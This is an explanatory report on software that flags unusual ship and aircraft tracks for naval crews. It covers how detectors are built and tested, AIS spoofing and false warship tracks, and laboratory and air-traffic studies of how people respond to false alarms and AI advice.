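A four-hour track has 24 reports, which make 300 possible stretches of consecutive reports. If at least three of six reports in a row are improbable, which happens by chance 1.6% of the time, the expected number of false alarms is 300 × 0.016, or nearly 5, so the pattern is not evidence of unusual behavior. If all six are improbable, the chance is one in a million and the expected number is 0.0003, low enough for an alert under most settings. In a 24-hour track, which has 10,440 possible stretches, the expected number for the same six reports is about 0.01. An alert requires stronger evidence in a longer track because there are more stretches in which a coincidence could occur.

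The calculation wrongly treats each report as independent of the others. A ship that slows in a headwind stays slow for hours, so one innocent cause can produce a long run of improbable reports. This happened on 25 March 2017, when several ships slowed in a wind of about 30 knots. Nguyen, Simonin and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Abnormal Vessel Behaviours from AIS data using GeoTrackNet*, had specialists investigate the resulting alert and others, using weather records and other information that the network never received. The specialists concluded that a cargo ship in another alert, which had left Brest and turned back, was probably on a test voyage after repairs.

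The length of a track also affects whether the software detects an anomaly. The cargo ship's voyages out and back each looked normal, and GeoTrackNet missed the anomaly when it kept only eight hours of each track but detected it with sixteen. A crew that needs an answer in ten minutes cannot wait for this kind of evidence, so it is much more useful to a shore centre.

The local thresholds allow for poor predictions where few ships go, so the software may also miss movements there that are both rare and forbidden. Nguyen and colleagues found that GeoTrackNet failed to report ships crossing the traffic lanes off Ushant and entering the separation area between them. A rule that checks positions against the chart would have caught those ships at once, so it makes sense to run both kinds of software.

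An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) applies this method to fishing vessels. Each input is a series of 50 AIS messages with six values per message, including speed, course and the time since the last message. The network compresses these 300 numbers into 75, then tries to rebuild the original 300.

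An ordinary autoencoder is trained on all vessels together, so it can miss anomalies that depend on context. Two longliners may follow almost identical tracks while one reports that it is fishing and the other that it is travelling. Both tracks look normal, but the second vessel may be hiding illegal fishing. One of the 2026 designs compresses all tracks with a shared network, then rebuilds them with a separate network for each combination of vessel type and reported status. If a longliner reports that it is travelling, a network trained only on travelling longliners rebuilds its track, and does so badly if the vessel is actually fishing.

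The alert threshold is also set separately for each combination, at the average error plus five standard deviations. An ordinary autoencoder flagged 234 of 108,220 test tracks with one threshold for all vessels and 292 with separate thresholds. Only 156 tracks were on both lists, so the choice of comparison group changed which vessels an operator would see much more than it changed how many.

If the errors followed a bell curve, only about one normal track in 3.5 million would exceed the limit of five standard deviations. The separate thresholds flagged about one track in 370. Either the data contained many unusual tracks or the errors do not follow a bell curve. Nobody can tell which, because the tracks have no verified labels showing which ones were unusual.

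The context comes from the vessel's own AIS messages, which limits what the method can detect. It can detect a false status that does not match the vessel's movement, but it has no basis for flagging a trawler that fishes illegally, moves like a trawler and correctly reports that it is fishing, unless a separate rule marks the area as closed.

Alerts from neural networks are harder for an operator to interpret than alerts based on rules or routes. GeoTrackNet can highlight the improbable stretch of track, and an autoencoder could show which values it reconstructed least accurately, but the operator still has to work out what the pattern means. For the ships off Brittany, that took specialists with weather data and port information.

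### Language models that explain a track

Some newer systems add a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to put results into words. *AIS-LLM* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes in 18 successive AIS reports, predicts the next 24, estimates the risk of collision and classifies the track as normal or abnormal. The system encodes the numbers and a written description of the same data separately, combines the two, and uses a separate output layer for each task.

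A small language model then turns the numerical results into a short written briefing. Park and colleagues had no explanations by human experts to train it on, so they used rules to generate them. A typical one reported the ship's position, speed and change of course and described its anomaly probability as low. The model therefore learned to imitate the output of those rules, and its text doesn't show which features of the track led to the classifier's answer.

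The sample briefing that Park and colleagues print contradicts itself. It describes a ship on a stable southeastward course whose heading has changed from 330° to 285°, but both headings are roughly northwest, almost the opposite direction. A larger model might avoid that mistake, but even a fluent and accurate briefing wouldn't tell the operator the reason for the alert. An operator in a hurry could easily mistake the briefing for a second opinion, though it comes from the same data and classification as the alert.

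A language model could be more useful for gathering facts that the operator would otherwise look up, such as the ship's last port, the local weather and how nearby ships are moving. The screen would need to show those facts separately from the model's interpretation so that someone could check them.

### Scoring aircraft for threat

Unusual behaviour is a poor guide to danger in the air because an attacker can fly like an airliner. Threat-evaluation software therefore scores features that help show whether an aircraft could attack the ship, and how soon. STARTLE and SYCOIEA, the programs in Britain's 2021 trial, dealt with air threats.

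| Feature | What raises the score | Harmless aircraft that may match it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast flight, which leaves less time to respond | An airliner at cruising speed |
| Height | Low flight or a descent | A helicopter, or an aircraft landing nearby |
| Heading | Flight towards the ship | Any aircraft on an air route that crosses the ship's position |
| Identification response | No reply, or an unexpected one | An aircraft with a faulty transponder |
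| Closest approach | A path that will pass near the ship soon | An airliner overhead |

The software calculates closest approach from the track. An aircraft 40 nautical miles from a stationary ship, flying at 450 knots and heading 10 degrees to one side of it, will pass about 7 miles away in a little over five minutes. If it turns 10 degrees towards the ship, the predicted distance falls to zero. Even a 3-degree error in the measured heading moves the prediction by about 2 miles, so a score that relies heavily on closest approach can jump when the aircraft has not manoeuvred.

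In a simple design, each feature adds points and the software alerts the crew when the total passes a threshold. Other designs combine the features by Bayes' rule. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, so the odds are 1 to 999. A missing identification reply is 10 times as common among hostile aircraft, flight towards the ship 5 times and low flight 4 times. Multiplying these gives odds of 200 to 999, or a probability of about 17%. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

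That multiplication is correct only if the features are independent within each group. If the ship lies off the end of a runway, harmless aircraft that fly towards it are usually landing, so they are also low. Low flight then adds almost no evidence beyond the heading. Without the factor of 4, the probability is under 5%. A threat score can therefore mislead a crew most in coastal waters, where airliners climb and descend close to the ship.

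The operator can see which features contributed to the score and challenge each one, which is an advantage over a neural network's error score. But the crew also needs an explanation of the weights, which specialists choose from doctrine, intelligence and past attacks. A crew that does not know how much a missing reply adds to the score cannot judge how much a faulty transponder would change it.

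### Turning scores into a workload

Two systems with identical scores can leave an operator with very different amounts of work, depending on how they combine sensors and present alerts.

Sensor fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one track for each contact. When a ship's AIS signal stops but radar still tracks it, the display can show a known ship that has stopped transmitting. Without fusion, the operator may get one alert for a lost AIS track and another for an unknown radar contact. Deciding which reports belong to the same contact is the difficult step. A ship making 12 knots moves about 370 metres in a minute, so the software has to project an old AIS report forward before matching it to a radar echo. In a crowded strait, a wrong match can make two ships doing nothing wrong look as if they have swapped identities.

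Fusion can also check a ship's reports against evidence the ship does not control. Soldi and colleagues describe a neural network that learns from AIS records how a ship's type relates to its length and width, then estimates a ship's type from its measurements in satellite images. A vessel that reports itself as a fishing boat but measures 200 metres in an image is worth investigating. Many types overlap in size, though, so a match between reported type and measured size is only weak evidence that the report is true.

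If software rescores a ship every ten minutes, three hours off its route could produce 18 alerts about the same behaviour. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* avoids this by grouping a ship's violations into episodes, using a rolling time window, a minimum number of violations and a gap with no violations. Grouping alerts across ships can also help. One alert that 40 ships in the same bay have jumped position points to interference much more clearly than 40 separate alerts. But an operator who closes the group may also dismiss the one ship in it that was falsifying its own position.

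Ranking puts the most important alerts at the top. The operator in the earlier example had time for only 80 of about 255 alerts. Checking them in order of arrival, the operator would find about 1.5 true ones. Checking the 80 with the highest scores would find about 4.3 with the same detector. The gain would be smaller aboard ship, because alerts arrive throughout the watch and the operator cannot wait for them all to arrive before starting.

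The ranking also has to combine how unusual a contact is with the harm it could do and the time left to check it. A slightly odd speedboat two miles away needs checking before a cargo ship on a bizarre course 60 miles away. By choosing the formula, the designer decides which contacts will go unchecked when the crew is busy.

When an operator marks an alert as harmless, some systems can add the track to their examples of normal behaviour or raise the alert threshold for similar contacts. On a ship that spends a month near the same fishing fleet, this could remove many repeated false alarms.

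Wrongly dismissing an alert makes the software less likely to flag similar tracks later. In the conformal example with 999 normal tracks, a track with five others at least as odd has a p of 0.6% and triggers an alert. Suppose the track belongs to a boat scouting the ship, but the operator dismisses the alert each time the boat visits. The software adds each dismissed track to the normal set. After five dismissals, the set holds 1,004 tracks, ten of them at least as odd as the next visit, so p is 11 ÷ 1,005, or 1.1%, which is too high to trigger an alert. Nobody checks the sixth visit, and the mistake goes unnoticed unless another sensor or a lookout detects the boat.

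An opponent could send harmless-looking boats until the crew's repeated dismissals trained the software to ignore them. Alert fatigue would have the same effect by accident, because when a tired operator clears 30 alerts without checking them, the software learns to treat all 30 contacts as harmless. Designers can reduce the risk by recording "checked and harmless" separately from "no time to check" and training the software only on the first. They can also make each dismissal stop counting after a few days or when the ship leaves the area, and show operators a random sample of the contacts that the software has learned to ignore.

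## How detectors perform on recorded ship tracks

Researchers usually test a detector by running it on stored AIS tracks and comparing its alerts with labels that mark the anomalous ones. Real labels are scarce because few tracks belong to confirmed smugglers or saboteurs, and most public AIS collections have no anomaly labels. Many researchers therefore alter some normal tracks and test whether the detector can find them. A good score shows that the detector can find those alterations, but it will find real saboteurs only if they behave in ways that resemble the altered tracks.

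### Artificial anomalies near Baltic cables

In *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026) tested a detector meant to help protect undersea cables in the Baltic Sea. They took 858 real voyages by general cargo ships between January 2017 and January 2019 and labelled them all normal.

The study used a technique from robot navigation to map the navigable corridors. Software scattered points across the map, discarded those on land and kept 2,284. It linked each point to its 25 nearest neighbours and removed any link that crossed a coastline. The remaining network shows where a ship can go. For each voyage, the software measured how far the ship strayed from this network, how much its speed and heading varied, and how long it spent near a cable.

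Oliva and colleagues then made 858 anomalous tracks by altering voyages in four ways. They added a regular weave of about 170 metres, replaced parts of the route with random steps, distorted tracks with an autoencoder, or multiplied a ship's speed by 1.8 to 2.2 within 500 metres of a cable. The speed increase is an odd stand-in for sabotage, because a cargo ship making 12 knots would cross the cable at 22 to 26 knots, which few such ships can reach, while a ship dragging its anchor would more likely slow down. Speed near cables is also one of the detector's measurements, an overlap Oliva and colleagues acknowledge.

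The detector is a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the tracks. On 343 tracks kept out of training, it produced these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tracks (171) | 122 | 49 |
| Real voyages (172) | 38 | 134 |

The detector flagged 71% of the altered tracks (its recall, or hit rate), and 76% of the tracks it flagged were altered (its precision, or predictive value on the test data). Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.837, so it would rank a randomly chosen altered track above a randomly chosen real voyage about 84% of the time.

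The precision is high because half the test tracks were anomalous. The detector wrongly flagged 22% of real voyages. Among 5,000 contacts with 5 of concern, the same error rates would give about 1,100 false alerts and 3.6 true ones, a precision of 0.3%. If the scores for normal and anomalous tracks follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to limit false alerts to 50 would cut recall to about 17%, or fewer than one of the five.

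The detector also scores completed voyages using measurements from the whole track, so the test does not show how early it could have raised an alert. Oliva and colleagues call the results a "controlled stress test" and say that independent real anomalies are still needed. They did not test the detector without the corridor map, so the results do not show how much the map contributed.

### Anomalies defined by equations

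In *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried to make artificial anomalies less arbitrary by defining each type with an equation. They used cargo-ship and tanker tracks recorded off western Australia from 2018 to 2020, cut into segments of 12 or 24 reports.

A language model, Qwen3-8B, gave every report in a stretch a score from 0 to 1 for how plausible an anomaly would be at that point. The scores determined where to put the anomaly and how large to make it, while the equations produced the altered values and the labels. For a false position, the rule was:

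sideways displacement ≥ 3 × (1 + plausibility score) × the track's average deviation

If a ship's positions usually deviate by 50 metres and the score is 0.5, the software moves the reported position at least 225 metres to one side. Scores from three sizes of the same language model correlated only moderately (0.52 to 0.71), so the choice of model partly determines what the test contains.

Hwang and colleagues ran 16 detectors on the results. The table gives the best scores on stretches of 12 reports when 5% of the stretches contained an anomaly. Average precision here is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. Guessing would score about 2.4%.

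| Anomaly | What the software changed | Best AUC | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected AIS activity | Position jumps sideways while reported speed and course stay the same | 0.546 | 2.8% |
| Route deviation | Speed and course shift over several reports, then return to normal | 0.944 | 28.8% |
| Close approach | An invented second ship passes within 0.1 to 0.3 nautical miles | 0.754 | 7.9% |

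The detectors found route deviations fairly well but detected false positions barely better than chance. One detector had an AUC of 0.944 on route deviations but an average precision of only 29%. When anomalies made up 1% of track stretches instead of 5%, the same detector's average precision fell to 5.5%. This drop is the base-rate effect, and real threats are probably much rarer than 1%.

The results also show that rarity can be a poor guide to what an expert would call an anomaly. Flagging the most unusual 50% of reports caught only 44% of the false positions, while flagging half of all reports at random would catch 50% on average.

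Close approaches were hard to find partly because most detectors looked at one ship at a time. In a separate test, Hwang and colleagues trained detectors on labelled examples and gave some of them both ships' tracks. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 16% to 42% on stretches of 12 reports. That figure uses the threshold that worked best on the test data, which a crew couldn't know in advance. Close approaches in this data can also last up to three hours, whereas a crew has only minutes to respond to a speedboat.

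Five researchers at a Korean ship-research institute judged whether 30 examples of each type of anomaly were realistic. They found 77% of the false positions, 83% of the route deviations and all of the close approaches plausible. But they rated half the close approaches too severe, which suggests that real ones could be harder to detect. The equation for route deviations only adds speed, so it does not represent a ship that slows down to loiter.

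AIS-LLM, the system that writes briefings about ship tracks, has a similar problem with its labels. Its developers created anomalies by shifting positions or changing headings and speeds in normal tracks from waters near the Greek port of Piraeus. Park and colleagues report a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.44, so about a third of the system's alerts were false and it missed more than half of the inserted anomalies. The precision would be the same on a watch at sea only if suspicious tracks were as common there as in the test.

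The developers also removed AIS messages with speeds above 30 knots, as likely errors, and all messages from within one nautical mile of the coast. This makes the data cleaner, but a warship in a strait needs to watch for fast boats leaving the shore.

### Tests against real events

Few tests use confirmed events. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, cite a 2022 review of 44 studies on AIS anomalies. None of the 44 studies reported checking its results against confirmed interference with satellite navigation, although governments announce such interference.

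Researchers usually rely on expert review instead. The specialists who investigated GeoTrackNet's alerts off Brittany could explain some of them with weather records and port information. This kind of review can estimate how many alerts are false, but it cannot count missed anomalies unless the specialists also examine tracks that triggered no alert. The five Korean researchers judged artificial anomalies rather than a detector's alerts. None of this work measures whether a watch officer would have wanted the alert.

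*A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes an index for comparing detectors on unlabelled tracks. Such an index may help engineers choose between designs, but they can't calculate precision or recall without knowing which ships were of concern.

Larger data sets can also lack anomaly labels. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* describes none. It offers free AIS data from April 2021 to December 2022, with about 2.29 billion data points according to its main text and a tenth of that according to its abstract. The data is mainly useful for testing how detectors handle strong seasonal change. The lakes freeze in winter and carry almost no traffic, then fill with small boats in summer, so a detector trained only on winter data would probably flag much of July's traffic as abnormal.

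Security-camera detectors can perform badly on unfamiliar data. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) set thresholds that caught 90% of anomalous video frames. Out of 36,000 frames recorded each hour, the median number of false alarms was 26,406 on the data sets the detectors had been trained for and 32,456 on other data sets, where the detectors did no better than chance. These rates do not predict alerts at sea, because ship tracks are different from video and one incident can fill many frames, but they show why a navy should not assume that a detector tested in the Baltic will work in the Red Sea.

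### Jamming and equipment faults

AIS positions normally come from satellite navigation, which jamming and spoofing can disrupt. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so a ship may stop reporting its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so a ship reports the wrong position. Spoofing in the eastern Mediterranean in 2023 and 2024 made more than 100 ships appear at airports at the same time, according to work cited by Park, Cho and Son.

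Park, Cho and Son developed a way to separate shared interference from one ship's odd behaviour, using 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 ships around Korea in November and December 2024. Their software works in three stages:

1. It removes communication errors, such as two ships using the same identity number or a relay sending an old position with a new time. Repeated old messages affected 34% of the ships.
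2. It marks jumps that imply a speed of at least 30 metres per second (58 knots), and gaps longer than both one minute and three times the ship's usual reporting interval.
3. It groups marks that lie within 10 kilometres and 30 minutes of each other. A group counts as possible interference only if it involves several ships and at least 60% of the ships in it are affected.

When there is a gap, the software also checks that messages are still arriving from outside the area. If the whole feed has stopped, the receiver is probably the cause.

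The second stage marked a gap for 65% of all ships and a jump for 14%. The third stage left 98 shared outages, involving 340 ships, and 48 shared distortions, involving 134. In one outage, five ships southwest of Jeju Island stopped transmitting at the same time for about 16 minutes, while 356 others within 150 kilometres continued. Another ship's reported position repeatedly jumped to the same false area on all 47 days it sent reports, but its neighbours were unaffected, and the researchers attributed the jumps to a fault on board.

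The Korean military announced GPS jamming during the study period but did not give the times and places needed to check individual events. Park, Cho and Son therefore could not calculate a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. Some of the 146 events may have causes other than jamming.

The method is also designed to ignore odd behavior by a single ship, which is often what a warship's crew cares about. AIS data alone cannot show why one ship has gone silent. An alerting system could use the method to tell an operator that an event affects many ships, but if it deleted every isolated event, it could hide a ship that was falsifying its own position.

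### False tracks and missing ships

Someone can also fake an AIS track for a ship that is somewhere else. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, found false tracks of nine Swedish naval vessels from February 2021 and searched for others with the same pattern in their AIS messages. The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?* reports that he had found nearly 100 American and European naval vessels with matching track segments and had confirmed false positions for 15 of them, from seven countries. SkyTruth's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021) presents the analysis.

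Some of these tracks could have been dangerous if a watch centre had believed them. One showed an American warship passing through the Kerch Strait, which Russia had closed to foreign warships. Bergman told NPR, the American public radio network, that a real transit would almost certainly have caused a major confrontation (carried by member station KENW, 2021). An alert for entering a closed zone would have matched the AIS data, but no ship was there.

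A detector that looks for impossible jumps can miss a fabricated track that moves smoothly. Bergman found a pattern in the messages themselves, and independent evidence can settle whether a track is real. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) reports that satellite images showed only empty sea at the false positions of the British carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and its escorts. A warship within radar range could make a similar check in minutes, while a shore centre may have to wait for a satellite image.

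Confirmed fakes like these would make good test cases, because the correct answer does not come from the detector or from an altered track. Such fakes also involve commercial ships. Global Fishing Watch, which monitors activity at sea, found strong evidence that four tankers broadcast false positions in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to hide visits to Russian ports.

Ships that do not transmit are missing from AIS test data. Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden* describes how researchers compared ships' reported positions with satellite images from 2017 to 2021 to find vessels that were not broadcasting. A detector that uses only AIS and has a recall of 90% finds 90% of the anomalies among ships that transmit, but it could still miss every silent vessel.

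### What a useful test would report

A crew needs to know how many false alerts to expect per watch. Engineers can estimate this without labelled threats by setting the threshold, replaying a month of ordinary traffic in the order it arrived, and counting the alerts in each of the 180 four-hour watches. Nearly all of those alerts will be false because real threats are rare. Engineers should report the worst watches as well as the average, since strong wind or jamming can trigger many alerts at once, and a night watch could have 60 alerts even if the average is five.

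The choice of score also affects how detectors rank. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compares a strict measure, under which one false alarm might lead users to switch the system off, with a more tolerant version. The tolerant version ranks a detector that never raises an alert lower than the strict one does, so a navy that used only the strict measure could favour such a detector.

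Measuring misses requires known cases, and the test should report confirmed events separately from artificial ones. It should also give the number of cases, because a perfect score on a small number can be luck. A detector with a true hit rate of only 55% would find all of five confirmed events about 5% of the time.

Tests should measure time to detection from the start of the suspicious behaviour to the alert, and give the detector only the data available at each moment. If a speedboat is ten minutes away and the software needs eight minutes of track before it raises an alert, the crew has two minutes left to check the alert. A test that scores completed tracks would still count this detection as a success.

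Finally, engineers should test the detector in a region and season absent from its training data, without adjusting the threshold first. With the Finnish data, they could train it on the open Baltic in winter and test it among the islands and small boats in July. If false alerts rise from five to 50 per watch, the navy will know that the system needs local data before a ship relies on it there.

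## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

Replaying recorded tracks can show how many false alerts a detector produces, but not how checking 250 of them affects the person who has to do it. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with students and pilots rather than sailors. In a typical experiment, the participant does a demanding task by hand while an automatic aid monitors something else and sounds an alarm. The experimenter sets how often the aid is wrong, so differences between groups should come from the aid's errors.

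### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is alert fatigue caused by false alarms. Writers on alarms usually credit the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote about it in the early 1980s. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) set out to measure the effect in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a task that needed concentration and coordination, and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

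About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to either every alarm or none.

Matching leads to more errors than always giving the response that is more likely to be right. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and a student cannot check them. Answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The loss is the same when 25% are true, because ignoring every alarm is then right 75% of the time and answering a random 25% is right 62.5%.

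Matching would be far worse at the predictive values likely at sea. The detector in the earlier example raises about 254 alerts, of which 1.9% are true. An operator who matched that rate would respond to about five of them, with roughly a 9% chance of including a true one. This is an extrapolation, because Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms that were true less than 25% of the time. A crew can also usually check an alert instead of guessing.

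False alarms also affect how quickly people respond. In 1995, Getty, Swets, Pickett and Gonthier linked low predictive value, meaning that a small share of alarms are true, to slower responses.

People can also respond too much to a useless warning. In an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end. They found these especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. A warship's crew could have the same difficulty ignoring an alert symbol drawn directly on a ship's track, even after learning that it means little.

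### Compliance and reliance

Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. A rational operator would base compliance on predictive value and reliance on negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged contacts that are harmless.

These two numbers can be very different. The detector in the earlier example leaves about 4,745 contacts unflagged and misses an average of 0.25 threats among them, a negative predictive value of 99.995%. A crew would be right to doubt each alert and still spend little time on unflagged contacts, unless they had reason to expect an attacker who looked normal.

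Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are independent and whether false alarms do more harm than misses. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on 60% of trials. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

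| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Failures the aid missed | Students' detection score (d′) | Students' response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The score d′ measures how well a person separates real failures from normal readings, and a person who guesses scores 0. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than students with no aid and took more than twice as long to respond. Students with the miss-prone aid did about as well as those with no aid.

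Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds to do so, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid. They were probably looking at the gauge before answering, yet they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. Every alarm from the miss-prone aid was true, and students answered these in 0.37 seconds, so the aid's misses had not weakened compliance.

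False alarms also seemed to weaken reliance. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, the average steering error was 243 units for students with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 for those with the miss-prone aid, and between about 100 and 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid apparently kept glancing at the gauge even though this aid never missed a failure.

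That result may not carry over to a ship. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, while software that flags 5% of contacts interrupts far less often per contact. With so many alarms, a student had good reason to look at the gauge early and be ready. Dixon and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that so many interruptions disturb the steering and that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to distrust the whole system. The groups were also small, with eight students in each before the researchers excluded one for unusually poor steering.

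False alarms may not always be worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, which used a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, Wickens and Colcombe found that alerts prone to misses also hurt performance.

Students in the gauge experiment could check the gauge before answering an alarm, but the researchers could only infer this checking from slower responses. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled earlier experiments that measured it. People more often complied with alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms were correct (higher predictive value). They also more often relied on silence without checking when silence more reliably meant there was no problem (higher negative predictive value). They checked more when the aid was worse.

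This makes some of the cry-wolf effect look sensible. A student who takes 1.3 seconds longer to answer because they read the gauge is doing what a navy would want from an operator whose alerts are mostly false. The same delay is harmful if the operator spends it on other work and then dismisses the alert without checking it. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from response time alone, so they also have to record what the person looked at.

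### The 70% figure

Wickens and Dixon (2007) synthesized earlier experiments and estimated that an unreliable aid stops being better than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe cite the same work for a figure nearer 75%. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's decisions that are correct, including decisions not to raise an alarm.

Later results fit the 70% figure only loosely. In one experiment with miss-prone alarms, four groups had aids that were 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% reliable. All four monitored better than people without an aid, but the 68.75% group had to spend more attention on monitoring, and its performance on the other task suffered. The type of error mattered at least as much as the number of errors in the gauge experiment, where both faulty aids were 60% reliable but only one clearly harmed detection.

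A more basic problem for a navy is that the figure comes from experiments in which the events to detect were common. If half of all trials contain a failure, an aid with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate is 95% reliable, and 95% of its alarms are true. At the base rate in the earlier example, the same aid is still 95% reliable, but only 1.9% of its alarms are true.

So a contract that requires "at least 70% reliability" would exclude almost no programs, and even one that never raised an alert would pass. A navy would learn more by asking for the predictive value and the negative predictive value separately, at the base rate it expects where the ship will operate.

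### A check against air traffic control

Laboratory findings can be checked against air traffic control, where professional controllers work for years with an alarm that is often false. The alarm, called a conflict alert, warns that two aircraft may come too close to each other. A 2009 analysis used radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, and how long the controller took to respond.

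Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. The analysis found no sign that controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts ignored more of the true ones or answered them later. They would have done so if the cry-wolf effect worked as it does with students.

There are several plausible reasons. A controller is already watching the aircraft and can often judge an alert at a glance, while a student with a badly designed gauge has to do arithmetic. The controller also has more at stake, because ignoring a true alert risks a collision rather than the loss of a small bonus. But with only five facilities to compare, a moderate effect could be hard to see.

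The alerts were also true about half the time, which is probably much more often than a warship's would be. Some controllers work with alerts that are almost always false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, a 2024 study, reports on 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of western Africa. Specialists reviewed the alerts and judged 313 to be false, which gives a predictive value of 0.6%, lower than in the example of the warship's detector. The 2009 result cannot show that controllers would keep responding well when so few alerts are true.

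For a warship, the most useful point in the comparison is that the controller has their own view of the traffic. An operator already following a fishing fleet on radar may be able to confirm or dismiss an alert about one of its boats in seconds. An operator who looks at that part of the plot only when an alert appears is more like the student.

### Accepting wrong advice

The opposite error is to accept an alert that the operator had good reason to reject. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this error in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a picture of a partly hidden aircraft and decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their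 answer.

How often participants changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated switching rate was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those a little further up, and 16% for those at the top. The researchers compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

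The drop in switching among the highest scorers is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The study is therefore better evidence that a little familiarity with AI increases switching than that expertise reduces it.

Switching answers after AI advice is also not the same as automation bias, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Participants got only 53% of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Those who scored perfectly in practice changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who got every practice picture wrong. This pattern is sensible if participants thought the AI was competent. They were not told that its advice was right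 only about half the time.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often people followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to show that the advice was wrong.

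Cadets dropped a correct decision for wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Among rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. In an older study of computer-aided diagnosis, Friedman and colleagues found that clinicians made the same kind of switch in 6% of cases.

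Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison can't establish that. The cadets got 77% of practice pictures right, against 52% for the other group, although the estimates adjust for this. They also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training", and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public made almost no distinction. But the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random in both cases, so the cadets were trusting a description unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. On a ship, a contractor's claim that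 a system is "fully tested" could similarly influence a crew that has never seen its error rates in local waters.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 519).

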